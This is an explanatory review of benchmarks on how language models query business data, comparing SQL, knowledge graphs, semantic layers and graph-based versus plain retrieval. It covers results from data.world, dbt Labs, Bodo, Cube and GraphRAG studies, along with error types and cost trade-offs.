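In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), who all worked at data.world, took 13 of the 199 tables in a standard data model for insurers and put a couple of rows of made-up data in each. They wrote 43 questions and had GPT-4 answer each one in two ways.

The SQL prompt contained the table definitions, the question and an instruction to return only a SQL query. The graph prompt contained an OWL ontology instead of the table definitions, and the instruction specified SPARQL instead of SQL. Neither prompt included example queries or data, and GPT-4 had no chance to correct mistakes. An answer counted as right if it matched the result of an expert's query. The researchers ran the test repeatedly over several weeks and scored each question by the share of runs in which GPT-4 answered it correctly.

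They also divided the questions into four groups, according to whether a question needed a calculation and whether it needed more than four tables.

| Group | Questions | SQL | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, few tables | 12 | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, few tables | 11 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Lookup, many tables | 10 | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, many tables | 10 | 0% | 38.5% |
| All | 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |

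A lookup over few tables might return every claim's number, opening date and closing date. A calculation over many tables might find the total loss on each policy, which requires nine. GPT-4 wrote no correct SQL queries for questions that needed more than four tables.

The model's mistakes also differed between the two languages. In SQL, it made up column names, filtered on values that weren't in the database, and joined tables wrongly. In SPARQL, it took wrong paths through the ontology or reversed a relation, but Sequeda and colleagues found no invented classes or relations. Some wrong answers were almost right. For example, when the question asked for claim numbers, one SQL query returned the database's internal identifier for each claim instead.

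Both conditions used the same database. Software from data.world translated each SPARQL query into SQL and ran it on the tables. The "graph" therefore consisted of the ontology and a set of rules, called a mapping, for deriving each class and relation from the tables.

### Definitions that only the graph had

The ontology and the mapping also contained information that was missing from the SQL prompt. One table lists the people connected with each policy and codes each person's role as "AG" for an agent or "PH" for a policyholder. The table definitions don't explain these codes, so a model writing SQL has to guess them, and a query that filters on "Agent" returns no rows. For the graph, people had already written the SQL that selects the right rows and put it in the mapping, so GPT-4 only had to use the relation "sold by agent". Of the 43 questions, 19 mention agents or policyholders, including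 nine of the ten lookups over many tables.

The codes can't explain every failure, because only three of the ten calculations over many tables mention an agent or a policyholder. The ten questions mostly add up losses and expenses, and the tables for these are confusing in another way. The Loss_Payment table contains only an identifier. The amount is in the Claim_Amount table, and the link from Loss_Payment points to a third table that wasn't among the 13. In the ontology, a claim has a loss payment, which has an amount.

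Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that people could call their result predictable, since the graph contains all the context a query needs. They conclude that companies should invest in such context, and specifically in "a data catalog platform with a knowledge graph architecture", the kind of product that data.world sells. But GPT-4 never received the definitions without the graph, so the experiment can't show how much of the 37.5-point gain came from the definitions and how much from the graph. The ontology check that Allemang and Sequeda added in 2024 raised the graph's score further but didn't separate the two effects.

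### Semantic layers and the rerun of eleven questions

A semantic layer is a maintained set of business definitions from which software generates database queries. It defines metrics, such as total loss, and the categories people can break them down by, called dimensions, such as claim number. SLayer, one such product, comes with a worked example based on the insurance benchmark. The example defines "total loss amount" as loss payments plus loss reserves. A model only has to request that metric by claim number, and the software writes the SQL, including the joins.

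The ontology and mapping did much the same job for data.world, and the two categories overlap. In their survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) discuss LinkedIn's use of a knowledge graph as an example of a semantic layer.

dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tried it on part of the benchmark in November 2023, within days of the paper. dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* covers the 11 questions that need a calculation over few tables. Three of them needed longer chains of joins than the layer's software could handle. On the other eight, GPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time. The company's staff also found that adding one plain-language description to the layer took several questions from never right to always right.

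Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, repeated the test for dbt Labs with two newer models, asking each question 20 times.

| Method and model | Eight questions in scope | Three out of scope | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | 26.9% | 48.3% | 32.7% |
| SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Layer, GPT-4 (2023) | 83.1% | 0% | 60.5% |
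| Layer, either 2026 model | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |

Better models had nearly doubled the score for direct SQL, without a graph or layer, from 32.7 to 64.5 percent. That is close to the 66.9 percent GPT-4 scored using data.world's graph on the same group of questions in 2023. The layer still did far better than direct SQL on the eight questions it covered. Its lead over all 11 was only about eight points because it scored zero on the other three, which GPT-5.3 Codex answered correctly in SQL every time.

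With more time to reason, the two GPT models that Ganz and Perigaud tried wrote better SQL, and their scores on the eight questions rose from 50 percent at the lowest setting to 65 percent at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.5 percent at every setting, as they would if they always got the same five questions right and the same three wrong. A model that doesn't know what a code means may well make the same wrong guess each time.

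Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to design the fewest new tables that would let the layer cover all 11 questions. It designed three, each joining several existing tables. They also gave these new tables to the models that wrote SQL.

| Model | SQL, original tables | SQL, with new tables | Layer, with new tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 84.1% | 100% |

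The new tables helped both models more than the layer did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tables added 25.5 points to direct SQL, and using the layer added another 8.2. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the gains were 19.6 and 15.9 points. The gains would probably be smaller on other questions, since the language model designed the tables with these 11 in mind.

The test has only 11 questions, so each is worth 9.1 points, and the layer's 8.2-point lead with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less than one question. Asking each question 20 times shows how consistent a system is, but gives little evidence of how it would do on other questions. The database is also small enough for all its table definitions to fit in the prompt, which Ganz and Perigaud say isn't practical for larger ones. Dave and colleagues describe an agent built on o1-preview, a 2024 model, that solved 91.2 percent of Spider, a benchmark with fairly small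 databases, but only 17.0 percent of Spider 2.0, whose databases often have more than a thousand columns.

### When the layer gets it wrong

Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer's query is guaranteed to be correct if the model "picks the right metric and dimensions". Suppose a user asks for total losses and the model requests loss payments, leaving out the reserves. The software will generate a faultless query for the wrong metric, and the user will see a plausible number. Silent errors like this are the most dangerous kind, and the article's later claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" holds only if the model chooses correctly.

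The layer did fail on some questions within its scope. In its comparison of models and reasoning settings, dbt Labs ran each question five times (*Comparing models and thinking effort*), so eight questions make 40 runs per setting. The number of failures can be calculated from the percentages.

| Model and setting | Score with the layer | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, each of four settings | 87.2–87.5% | 5 of about 40 |
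| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 95.0% | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 97.5% | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 97.5% | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with new tables | 98.2% | 4 of 220 |

Ganz and Perigaud don't say whether these runs returned error messages, right numbers with a column missing, or wrong numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 failed five times at every setting, as it would if it got one question wrong on every run. That looks more like a consistent misreading of one question than unrelated mistakes, but a misreading could produce either an error message or a wrong number.

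The zeros on the three out-of-scope questions are also unclear. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) attributes them to joins that the layer cannot express. Ganz and Perigaud say that when the layer fails, it returns an error message, but a system that answered a slightly different question with a wrong number would also score zero.

dbt Labs' 2023 results contained an error that nobody at the company had noticed. A reader pointed out that the question about the average time to settle a claim had given incorrect results, because two databases use different versions of SQL. The company corrected its figures but didn't say whether the mistake had affected the layer, direct SQL or both.

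The published scores support a weaker claim. With the new tables and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the layer made at most 4 silent errors in 220 answers, while direct SQL made at most 22.

### Bodo's perfect score

In September 2026, Muller-Molina reported in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* that a system from Bodo had answered the same 11 questions correctly in all 220 runs. The system used the original tables, without the three that dbt Labs had added.

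Before anyone asks a question, Bodo's software builds a graph of the database's tables, columns and the links between them. It computes statistics for each column, uses a language model to turn them into short descriptions, and indexes the stored values so it can find the column a value comes from. To answer a question, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes queries in PyDough, a small language for following links in this graph, and a compiler turns them into SQL.

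For each question, the model writes five trial queries to find the relevant columns and then three candidates for the final query. The software runs all three and compares the results. If they differ, another model call picks one. Each question takes about 11 calls and costs 1.5 cents.

Bodo's software gathered from the database itself much of what people had written by hand for data.world and dbt Labs. Four of the 11 questions depend on a link that passes through a table missing from the definitions, and the software worked out that link from column names and data. But Muller-Molina doesn't report results without the graph, the descriptions or the voting, so it's unclear which of them mattered. He also ran the queries on a different database engine because dbt Labs' engine requires an account. He calls 98.2 percent dbt Labs' best result, leaving out the 100 percent that GPT-5.3 Codex reached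 with the layer and the new tables.

A perfect score on 11 questions is weak evidence about other questions. When every answer in a sample of *n* is right, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to:

*n* / (*n* + *z*²) = 11 / (11 + 3.84) ≈ 74 percent

The 11 questions aren't a random sample of what an insurer's staff ask, and they have been public since 2023, so a model may have seen them in training. Even if they were a random sample, the system's true accuracy could be as low as 74 percent.

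Muller-Molina argues that the model can't get a join wrong because it never writes one. The model can still follow the wrong link, as GPT-4 did in SPARQL. He is more careful than Ganz and Perigaud about silent errors and says only that "some fraction" of them become visible failures.

### The same definitions as plain text

In the Acme example, somebody had to decide that a chain of "owns" links counts as control. They could record that decision in an ontology, a semantic layer or a sentence of English. Two studies from 2026 help separate the effect of the decision itself (the content) from the effect of where it is recorded (the format).

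In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave models written definitions but no graph. Both work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer. They used 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables, but dropped one question because its reference query was too heavy to run. Each model wrote one SQL query per question, first with the table definitions alone and then with a text document added. The document is 8,969 characters long, about twice the 4 KB they report.

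An analyst wrote it like notes for a new colleague. It explains, for instance, that "sales" means online sales unless the question says otherwise, and that promotion number 1 means no discount. It also explains that the inventory table has a separate stock count for each day. Without that note, models often added up the daily counts and overstated the stock about a thousandfold.

| Model | Tables only | With document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
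|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, even though nothing forced the models to follow it. The differences between models were too small to rule out chance, with or without the document. With it, each model also answered a few questions incorrectly that it had answered correctly from the tables alone.

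The test somewhat favoured the document. Many questions were designed to depend on conventions the document explains, and its author knew the database, though not the final wording of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers in both conditions, including its own, so any bias should largely cancel out in the gains.

With the document, nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev didn't count how many were silent errors, but they note that the typical wrong query ran normally and returned rows. They also didn't test a semantic layer that generates the SQL itself, as Cube's product does, so their results don't show what such software would add to the written definitions.

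They also cite an earlier result from BIRD, another SQL benchmark. Adding one sentence of background knowledge per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9 to 54.9 percent and that of human experts from 72.4 to 93.0 percent. The experts gained about as much as GPT-4, which suggests that both lacked information more than skill.

### SPARQL and SQL from the same ontology

When Fitch and Kurtz shortened their ontology of brain scans, the best SPARQL score fell from 100 percent to as low as 5 percent. Most of that drop reflects lost content, because the shorter versions left out comments or readable names. Grouping the properties in the short list of names by class was the closest to a pure change of format, and it raised the score from 13 questions to 14.

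Fitch and Kurtz also compared SPARQL with SQL on the same content. Software converted the ontology into a relational database, keeping its names and turning its comments into notes on the columns. Models then wrote SQL for the same 21 questions. The best SQL score was 57 percent with the notes and 43 percent without them, compared with 100 percent for SPARQL.

The comparison was tilted towards the graph, so its win is less clear than it looks. Fitch and Kurtz had developed the ontology and the instructions by testing SPARQL queries. The software that made the tables produced one with 182 columns, and Fitch and Kurtz expect hand-designed tables to narrow the gap. Two of the questions that SQL failed were requests for all the properties of a record and for the classes in the ontology. Such requests are easy to express in SPARQL but awkward in SQL.

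The advantage also depended on the model.

| Model | Best SPARQL score | Best SQL score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 57% | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, two versions | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, three versions | 95–100% | 52–57% |

The two smallest models did better in SQL, and only Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 40 points or more in favour of SPARQL. Fitch and Kurtz cite a study by Vejvar and Fujimoto in which small trained models, given very brief descriptions of the data, got 29.7 percent right in SQL and 17.2 percent in SPARQL. They conclude that neither language is easier in general, and that which one is easier depends on how much meaning each description carries.

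None of these studies compared a graph with a carefully designed database that came with the same definitions, so it is still unknown how much of data.world's 37.5-point gain came from the graph itself. Cube's results suggest that written definitions could have produced a good part of it, though those results come from another database and newer models.

### What a refusal costs

A company choosing between direct SQL and a semantic layer also has to consider how each one fails. The user loses time when the semantic layer returns an error message, but may act on a wrong number returned by a SQL query.

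Suppose a company's staff ask 1,000 questions. The layer covers 700 of them and returns an error message for the other 300. It gets 2 percent of the 700 wrong, which makes 14 silent errors. Direct SQL answers every question and gets 10 percent wrong, which makes 100 silent errors. The 70 percent coverage is hypothetical, but the error rates are roughly those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with dbt Labs' new tables, on the pessimistic assumption that every failure was silent.

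Each refusal costs $30, because an analyst then has to write the query. If a silent error costs *S* on average, the totals are:

Layer: 300 × $30 + 14*S*

Direct SQL: 100*S*

Direct SQL is cheaper when *S* is below about $105. Above that, the layer is cheaper, even though it answers only 686 questions correctly, compared with 900 for direct SQL.

Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer where it applies and direct SQL for the rest. If SQL is wrong on 10 percent of the remaining 300 questions too, this combination produces 44 silent errors and no refusals.

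| Average cost of a silent error | Layer alone | Direct SQL alone | Layer, then SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9,700 | $5,000 | $2,200 |
| $500 | $16,000 | $50,000 | $22,000 |

The combination is by far the cheapest at $50, which might suit an analyst exploring the data who will check anything surprising. It is better to let the layer return no answer at $500, which might suit figures for a regulator.

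For a question that the layer doesn't cover, let *R* be the cost of a refusal and *w* the chance that direct SQL gives a wrong answer. Refusing is cheaper when:

*w* > *R* / *S*

If a refusal costs $30 and a silent error costs $500, the highest acceptable error rate is 6 percent, so a rate of 10 percent is too high. If a silent error costs $50 instead, the limit rises to 60 percent.

The company needs to measure *w* on the questions that the layer doesn't cover, because the error rate on those questions can differ greatly from the overall rate. On dbt Labs' three out-of-scope questions, with the original tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 30 percent of its SQL answers wrong and GPT-5.3 Codex got none wrong. If a silent error cost $200, the threshold would be 15 percent. If the models' error rates also held more widely, the company should use direct SQL for these questions if it runs GPT-5.3 Codex,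 and pass them to an analyst if it runs Claude Sonnet 4.6.

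## Comparing graph-based and plain text retrieval on documents

Many organisations have documents such as contracts, filings and research papers, but no database to put a semantic layer or a graph on. They usually query these documents with plain retrieval, in which software splits the text into passages and converts each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. GraphRAG adds a graph extracted from the same documents. Bonifati, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that retrieval with graphs has made models more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Controlled comparisons support the accuracy claim for some kinds of question, but they hardly test interpretability or trustworthiness.

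### Summaries or passages

Microsoft researchers introduced GraphRAG in 2024. Before anyone asks a question, a model extracts entities and relations from every passage and writes a short description of each. An algorithm then divides the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links to each other and few to the rest, and splits large communities into smaller ones. The model then summarizes each community. When a question arrives, a model rates the summaries for relevance, and the system writes its answer from the highest-rated ones.

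Acme and its subsidiaries would probably form one community, with a summary of how the group has grown in Ireland. Such a summary helps answer questions that no single filing covers, such as "What is this group's strategy?"

HippoRAG, also from 2024, uses its graph to choose passages. Suppose again that the notice of Birch's purchase of Cedar doesn't mention Acme, so a search for Acme could miss it. HippoRAG can reach it with a method called personalised PageRank, which starts from the things named in the question and passes a score along the links:

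score(*v*) = (1 − *d*) × start(*v*) + *d* × Σ score(*u*) / links(*u*)

The sum covers every *u* that links to *v*, and *d* is usually 0.85. The first term keeps returning part of the score to the starting points, so the search stays close to the question.

This example uses a simplified graph that links each passage to the companies it mentions, and it ignores *d*. Acme starts with a score of 1 and passes it to the annual report, the only passage that mentions it. The report divides the score equally among Acme, Birch and Delta, which get 1/3 each. Birch divides its share equally between the report and the notice, so the notice gets 1/6. The notice can now be selected, although it shares no company name with the question.

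LightRAG matches keywords from the question to entities and relations and adds their immediate neighbours. Zeng, Luo and colleagues explain in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) that it then gives the model the descriptions of these entities and relations together with the source text. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out relations. Its graph records only which entities each sentence and passage mentions, and a lightweight program can find these mentions without a large language model.

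| System | What the model reads | What a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Passages | The answer against the passages |
| HippoRAG, LinearRAG | Passages chosen through a graph | The answer against the passages |
| LightRAG | Passages and model-written descriptions | The answer against the passages, and the descriptions where it relies on them |
| GraphRAG | Model-written summaries of communities | The answer against the summaries, and the summaries against the passages behind them |

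An answer built on summaries is harder to check because a citation to a summary shows only that the answer agrees with other generated text. If the summary wrongly puts Cedar in Cork, a faithful answer will repeat the mistake. To find it, the reader has to trace the summary back through the descriptions to the filings, and a sentence about the group's growth may draw on a dozen filings. Summaries also make updates harder. If Cedar moves to Lyon, plain retrieval needs only the new filing in its index, while GraphRAG has to rewrite the summary of every community that includes Cedar.

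*Beyond Vector Search*, a paper on financial documents, argues that plain retrieval doesn't show why the software chose a passage, and proposes a graph of passages that does. In the Acme example, a developer could see that the search reached the notice through Birch. That would help diagnose a bad search, but a reader would still have to open the notice to see whether it supports the answer.

### Judges that prefer the first answer and the longer one

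Broad questions have no single correct answer, so the first tests of GraphRAG and LightRAG used a language model as judge. The judge compared two answers to the same question and picked the one that was more comprehensive, more varied or more helpful. Each system's score was the share of questions it won.

Zeng and colleagues found problems with the questions and the judging. A model had written the questions from rough summaries of the documents, so some had little to do with the contents. One question for a Harry Potter novel was which quantitative methods could predict box office success.

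One test of the judge compared two sets of answers that LightRAG had given to the same questions. Neither set should have won, but the judge favoured whichever answer came first, and the win rates could differ by more than 30 percent. The judge also favoured longer answers, and its verdicts varied from one run to the next. LightRAG usually wrote longer answers than plain retrieval, and the original tests always put its answer first.

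Zeng and colleagues then showed the judge each pair in both orders, lengthened the shorter answer to match the longer one, and repeated the whole evaluation several times. They also wrote new questions from a graph of the documents and its underlying text. LightRAG, which had beaten plain retrieval by 72 percent to 28 under the old procedure, lost narrowly under the new one. A third system, FastGraphRAG, still beat plain retrieval, but by less than 10 percent.

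Some of the early advantage remains after such corrections. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports tests on two sets of summarising tasks, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 as judges. Both judges were sensitive to the order of the answers, GPT-4o more so. When the results were averaged over both orders, answers from GraphRAG's community summaries were still judged more diverse. This is expected of summaries that cover a whole collection, though a diverse answer can still be wrong.

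### Scores by type of question

Tests with reference answers avoid having to judge two texts against each other. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, GraphRAG-Bench, built from old novels and medical guidelines. Its questions have four levels of difficulty. The easiest ask for a single fact, such as which region of France Mont St. Michel is in. Others require connecting several facts or summarising scattered information, and the last group asks for creative writing, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. All systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives accuracy in percent, a score that combines similarity to the reference answer with factual agreement. HippoRAG2 is HippoRAG's successor.

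| Questions | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, single facts | 60.9 | 49.3 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Novels, reasoning | 42.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Novels, summaries | 51.3 | 64.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 |
| Novels, creative | 38.3 | 39.1 | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| Medical, single facts | 64.7 | 38.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Medical, reasoning | 58.6 | 47.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Medical, summaries | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
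| Medical, creative | 60.6 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that plain retrieval is good enough for single facts and that graphs help with harder questions. The results on novels fit this pattern well. On medical guidelines, however, HippoRAG2's lead over plain retrieval on reasoning questions shrinks from 10 points to 3, and Microsoft's GraphRAG does worse than plain retrieval on every type of question. The graphs probably had less to add there because plain retrieval already found 86 percent of the evidence needed for the medical reasoning questions, compared with 64 percent for the novels.

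The graph-based systems led on summary accuracy, but their answers covered less of the relevant evidence. On the novels, plain retrieval covered 84 percent of it, GraphRAG 76 percent and HippoRAG2 71 percent. On the medical guidelines, the figures were 79, 23 and 46 percent respectively. Someone who needs every relevant point might therefore prefer plain retrieval, despite its lower accuracy score. The questions may also favour graphs somewhat, because Xiang and colleagues generated them from structures they had extracted from the text.

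Zhuang and colleagues used three older sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages, plus the medical questions from GraphRAG-Bench. All the systems again ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a model compared their answers with the reference answers.

| Test | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | LightRAG | HippoRAG2 | LinearRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.2 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
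| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.4 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 55.0 | 63.7 |
| MuSiQue | 15.8 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| Medical | 42.1 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG beat plain retrieval by 5 to 21 points on the three question sets that require several passages. On the medical questions, plain retrieval beat all eight existing graph systems in the comparison and came within 2 points of LinearRAG.

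LinearRAG's results cast some doubt on the idea that graphs help because they hold structured facts, though Zhuang and colleagues developed the system themselves, and an independent test would be stronger evidence. LinearRAG's graph has no relations, so it contains no triple that anyone could look up or correct. The graph is an index that connects passages through the names they share, and the facts stay in the text. Zhuang and colleagues think that extracting relations does more harm than good, because the extraction is expensive and makes mistakes such as dropping a "not".

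Documents that closely resemble each other are another hard case for plain retrieval. The Vector Institute's *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* describes a test with 100 questions about figures in technology companies' quarterly filings, such as how much Apple's research spending rose between two quarters. The institute, a Canadian AI research centre, built a system that finds entities similar to the question, follows their links, and selects the passages with the strongest connections to them. With GPT-4o, the system answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, against 40 percent for plain retrieval. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 56 and 36 percent. A ready-made version of GraphRAG with unadjusted prompts scored only about 20 percent in an early trial.

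The comparison has a flaw, however. Extraction had often lost track of which filing a figure came from, so the institute added the filing's title to each entity's name before indexing it. The plain system showed the title to the model but left it out of the index. This difference in indexing may explain much of the gap on questions that depend on finding the right quarter, and adding titles to the plain index would have been far less work than building a graph.

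### More evidence and worse answers

Graph-based retrieval can find more of the relevant evidence, but it also brings in irrelevant material. On the medical questions, Zhuang and colleagues measured context relevance, which is how well the retrieved text matches the question. Systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG scored between 37 and 55 percent, while plain retrieval scored 63 percent. The measure probably favours plain retrieval, which selects passages by their similarity to the question. The notice about Birch and Cedar would score poorly even though it is essential. On the novels, however, Xiang and colleagues found slightly higher relevance for HippoRAG2 than for plain retrieval with reranking.

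Answer accuracy is a better test than the amount of evidence retrieved, and extra evidence often doesn't improve it. On the reasoning questions about novels, the graph-based system HippoRAG retrieved 88 percent of the evidence, compared with 64 percent for plain text retrieval. But it answered only 39 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for plain text retrieval.

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, using a medical collection that has both text and a ready-made graph. The collection covers about 129,000 genes, drugs, diseases and other entities, with 8.1 million relations between them. They compared nine set-ups, all running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on human-written questions. The table shows how often each set-up's first answer was correct.

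| Set-up | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 61.5% |
| Text descriptions with each thing's relations added as text | 69.7% |
| Ready-made graph only | 13.8% |
| Text and a graph extracted from it | 56.0% |
| Text and the ready-made graph | 64.2% |
| Agent that searches the text repeatedly | 68.8% |
| Agent that searches the text and the ready-made graph | 60.6% |

The test had 109 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about nine points, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The best result came from copying the graph's relations into the text and using plain retrieval. As with the business definitions in the last section, the content seems to have mattered more than the format. The graph that software extracted from the text scored lower than the text alone.

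Chen and colleagues then widened the search in several ways. The next table compares each system's original settings with those that retrieved the most correct entities.

| System | Correct entities retrieved | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text and ready-made graph | 77.5% → 83.5% | 64.2% → 60.6% |
| Agent with text | 83.8% → 94.4% | 68.8% → 54.1% |
| Agent with text and graph | 84.2% → 89.1% | 60.6% → 52.3% |

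In all three cases the system found more of the correct entities but gave fewer correct answers. The widest agent searches also sent several queries at once, so breadth may not be the only cause. In the widest graph search, Chen and colleagues found that the correct entities the model included in its answer appeared on average about a tenth of the way into the retrieved text, while those it left out appeared on average more than a third of the way in. Newer models may read long material more evenly.

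These results are a reason for caution about a claim Microsoft made in November 2026. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph* reports that adding a graph to the company's retrieval service for agents improved evidence recall by 43 percent while using 52 percent fewer tokens than retrieval alone. Microsoft sells the service, and evidence recall measures how much of the relevant evidence the service finds, not how often the answer is right.

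### Agents, long prompts and token costs

An agent that searches repeatedly can make some of the connections that a graph would store. If asked about Acme's Irish companies, it might search for Acme's subsidiaries and find Birch, then search for Birch's subsidiaries and find Cedar. This avoids extracting a graph beforehand, but the agent has to find the same links again for every question.

Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, compared plain retrieval with five graph methods as tools for agents that can search repeatedly. They kept the model and the amount of retrieval the same for every method and used complete test sets. Some agents followed written instructions, and others had been trained to search with reinforcement learning. Repeated searching greatly improved plain retrieval and narrowed its gap to the graph methods, especially with the trained agents. The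 graph methods stayed ahead on complex, multi-step questions, and the agents searched more consistently with them. Fan and colleagues consider a graph worthwhile when it will be used for enough questions to justify building it.

When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the graph as a second tool, its score fell, but only by nine questions. The two studies used different collections and agents, so they don't directly contradict each other.

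Repeated searching uses many tokens because the model rereads the earlier results at every step. Chen and colleagues' agent used about 237,000 tokens per question with text alone and 466,000 with both text and graph. A single search of text and graph used 49,000. Removing duplicates and writing the graph more compactly cut that to 23,000 with almost no change in accuracy. On one question, about why prostate cancer is rising in California's farming areas, the agent made 13 searches, exceeded the model's maximum input length five times, and ended with only limited information.

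Token use also varies greatly among graph methods. Xiang and colleagues give these averages for the prompts in the tests on novels:

| System | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 879 |
| HippoRAG2 | 1,008 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| GraphRAG, searching around particular entities | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 100,832 |
| GraphRAG, using community summaries | 331,375 |

Their text gives figures about a tenth as large for LightRAG and for GraphRAG with community summaries, so one of the two sets must be wrong. Even the lower figures are more than ten times those for plain retrieval and HippoRAG2. If the higher figures are right, a LightRAG prompt is about as long as a 75,000-word novel, and a model that can take a prompt of that length could read many of the novels whole.

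For small collections, putting all the documents in the prompt is therefore a serious alternative to retrieval. An intermediate option is to retrieve longer passages. LongRAG, a 2024 paper, describes a system that fetches fewer than eight units of about 4,000 tokens each, and reports better results than traditional retrieval on four datasets. Longer passages would keep the definition of "the Company" closer to the sentence that depends on it, but they can't connect two filings that are far apart in the collection.

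Building the graph can also use tokens. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Zhuang and colleagues counted about 87 million tokens for indexing and retrieval with LightRAG, 6 million with HippoRAG2 and none with LinearRAG. Over the 1,000 test questions, that averages about 87,000 tokens per question for LightRAG, which scored lowest of the three, and 6,200 for HippoRAG2, excluding the tokens used to write the answers.

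### Correct answers without the evidence

Comparing answers with a reference removes the judge's bias toward long answers, but it doesn't show where an answer came from. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) object in *TRIAGE* that most evaluations of graph-based retrieval assess only the answer, not what the system retrieved. If the search misses a fact, the model may supply it from memory, and the failed search then counts as a success. This could have happened often in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, because GPT-4o-mini answered 42 percent of the medical questions correctly without seeing any documents.

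TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose checking the retrieved part of the graph before the model writes anything. Software tests whether the things named in the question are in the graph, whether the search retrieved them, and whether a path connects them. The check needs no reference answer, so a company could run it on every question its staff ask.

The experiment used a small ready-made graph of 2,839 triples, 96 artificial questions of the form "How are X and Y related?" and five retrieval methods, which gave 480 cases. In the 245 cases where the search retrieved everything named in the question, it retrieved the complete correct answer 98 percent of the time. In the other 235 cases it did so only 45 percent of the time, yet the model's answer counted as right in 82 percent of those 235 cases. So in at least 87 cases, the model's answer counted as right although the search had missed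 at least part of the correct answer.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues attribute this to the model's memory. The scoring may explain part of it, because the retrieved material had to include every correct answer, while the model's reply needed only one. The test also used a finished graph, so it doesn't show how the check would perform on a graph extracted from documents.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a complete answer. For the Acme question, a search that retrieves only the path from Acme through Birch and Cork to Ireland passes all three tests. The result includes both named things and a path connecting them, but it omits Cedar.

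### Faithfulness and ease of checking

Two of the comparisons measured faithfulness, or how closely an answer agrees with the retrieved material. In *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ghanadian, Kamali and Tekieh (2026) tested a chatbot for Canada's health ministry on research about pesticides. For questions about a single paper, average faithfulness was 0.84 with plain retrieval and 0.79 with a graph. For questions about a collection of papers, the averages were 0.83 and 0.76. Combining the two methods scored about the same as plain retrieval alone. Ghanadian and colleagues write that the graph gave more coherent answers, but they didn't measure coherence.

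Xiang and colleagues mostly found higher faithfulness with graph-based retrieval than with plain retrieval, though they scored faithfulness only for creative writing. Plain retrieval reached 49 percent on the novels and 37 percent on the medical guidelines, compared with 72 and 69 percent for HippoRAG and 57 and 79 percent for LightRAG. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored higher than plain retrieval on the novels and slightly lower on the guidelines.

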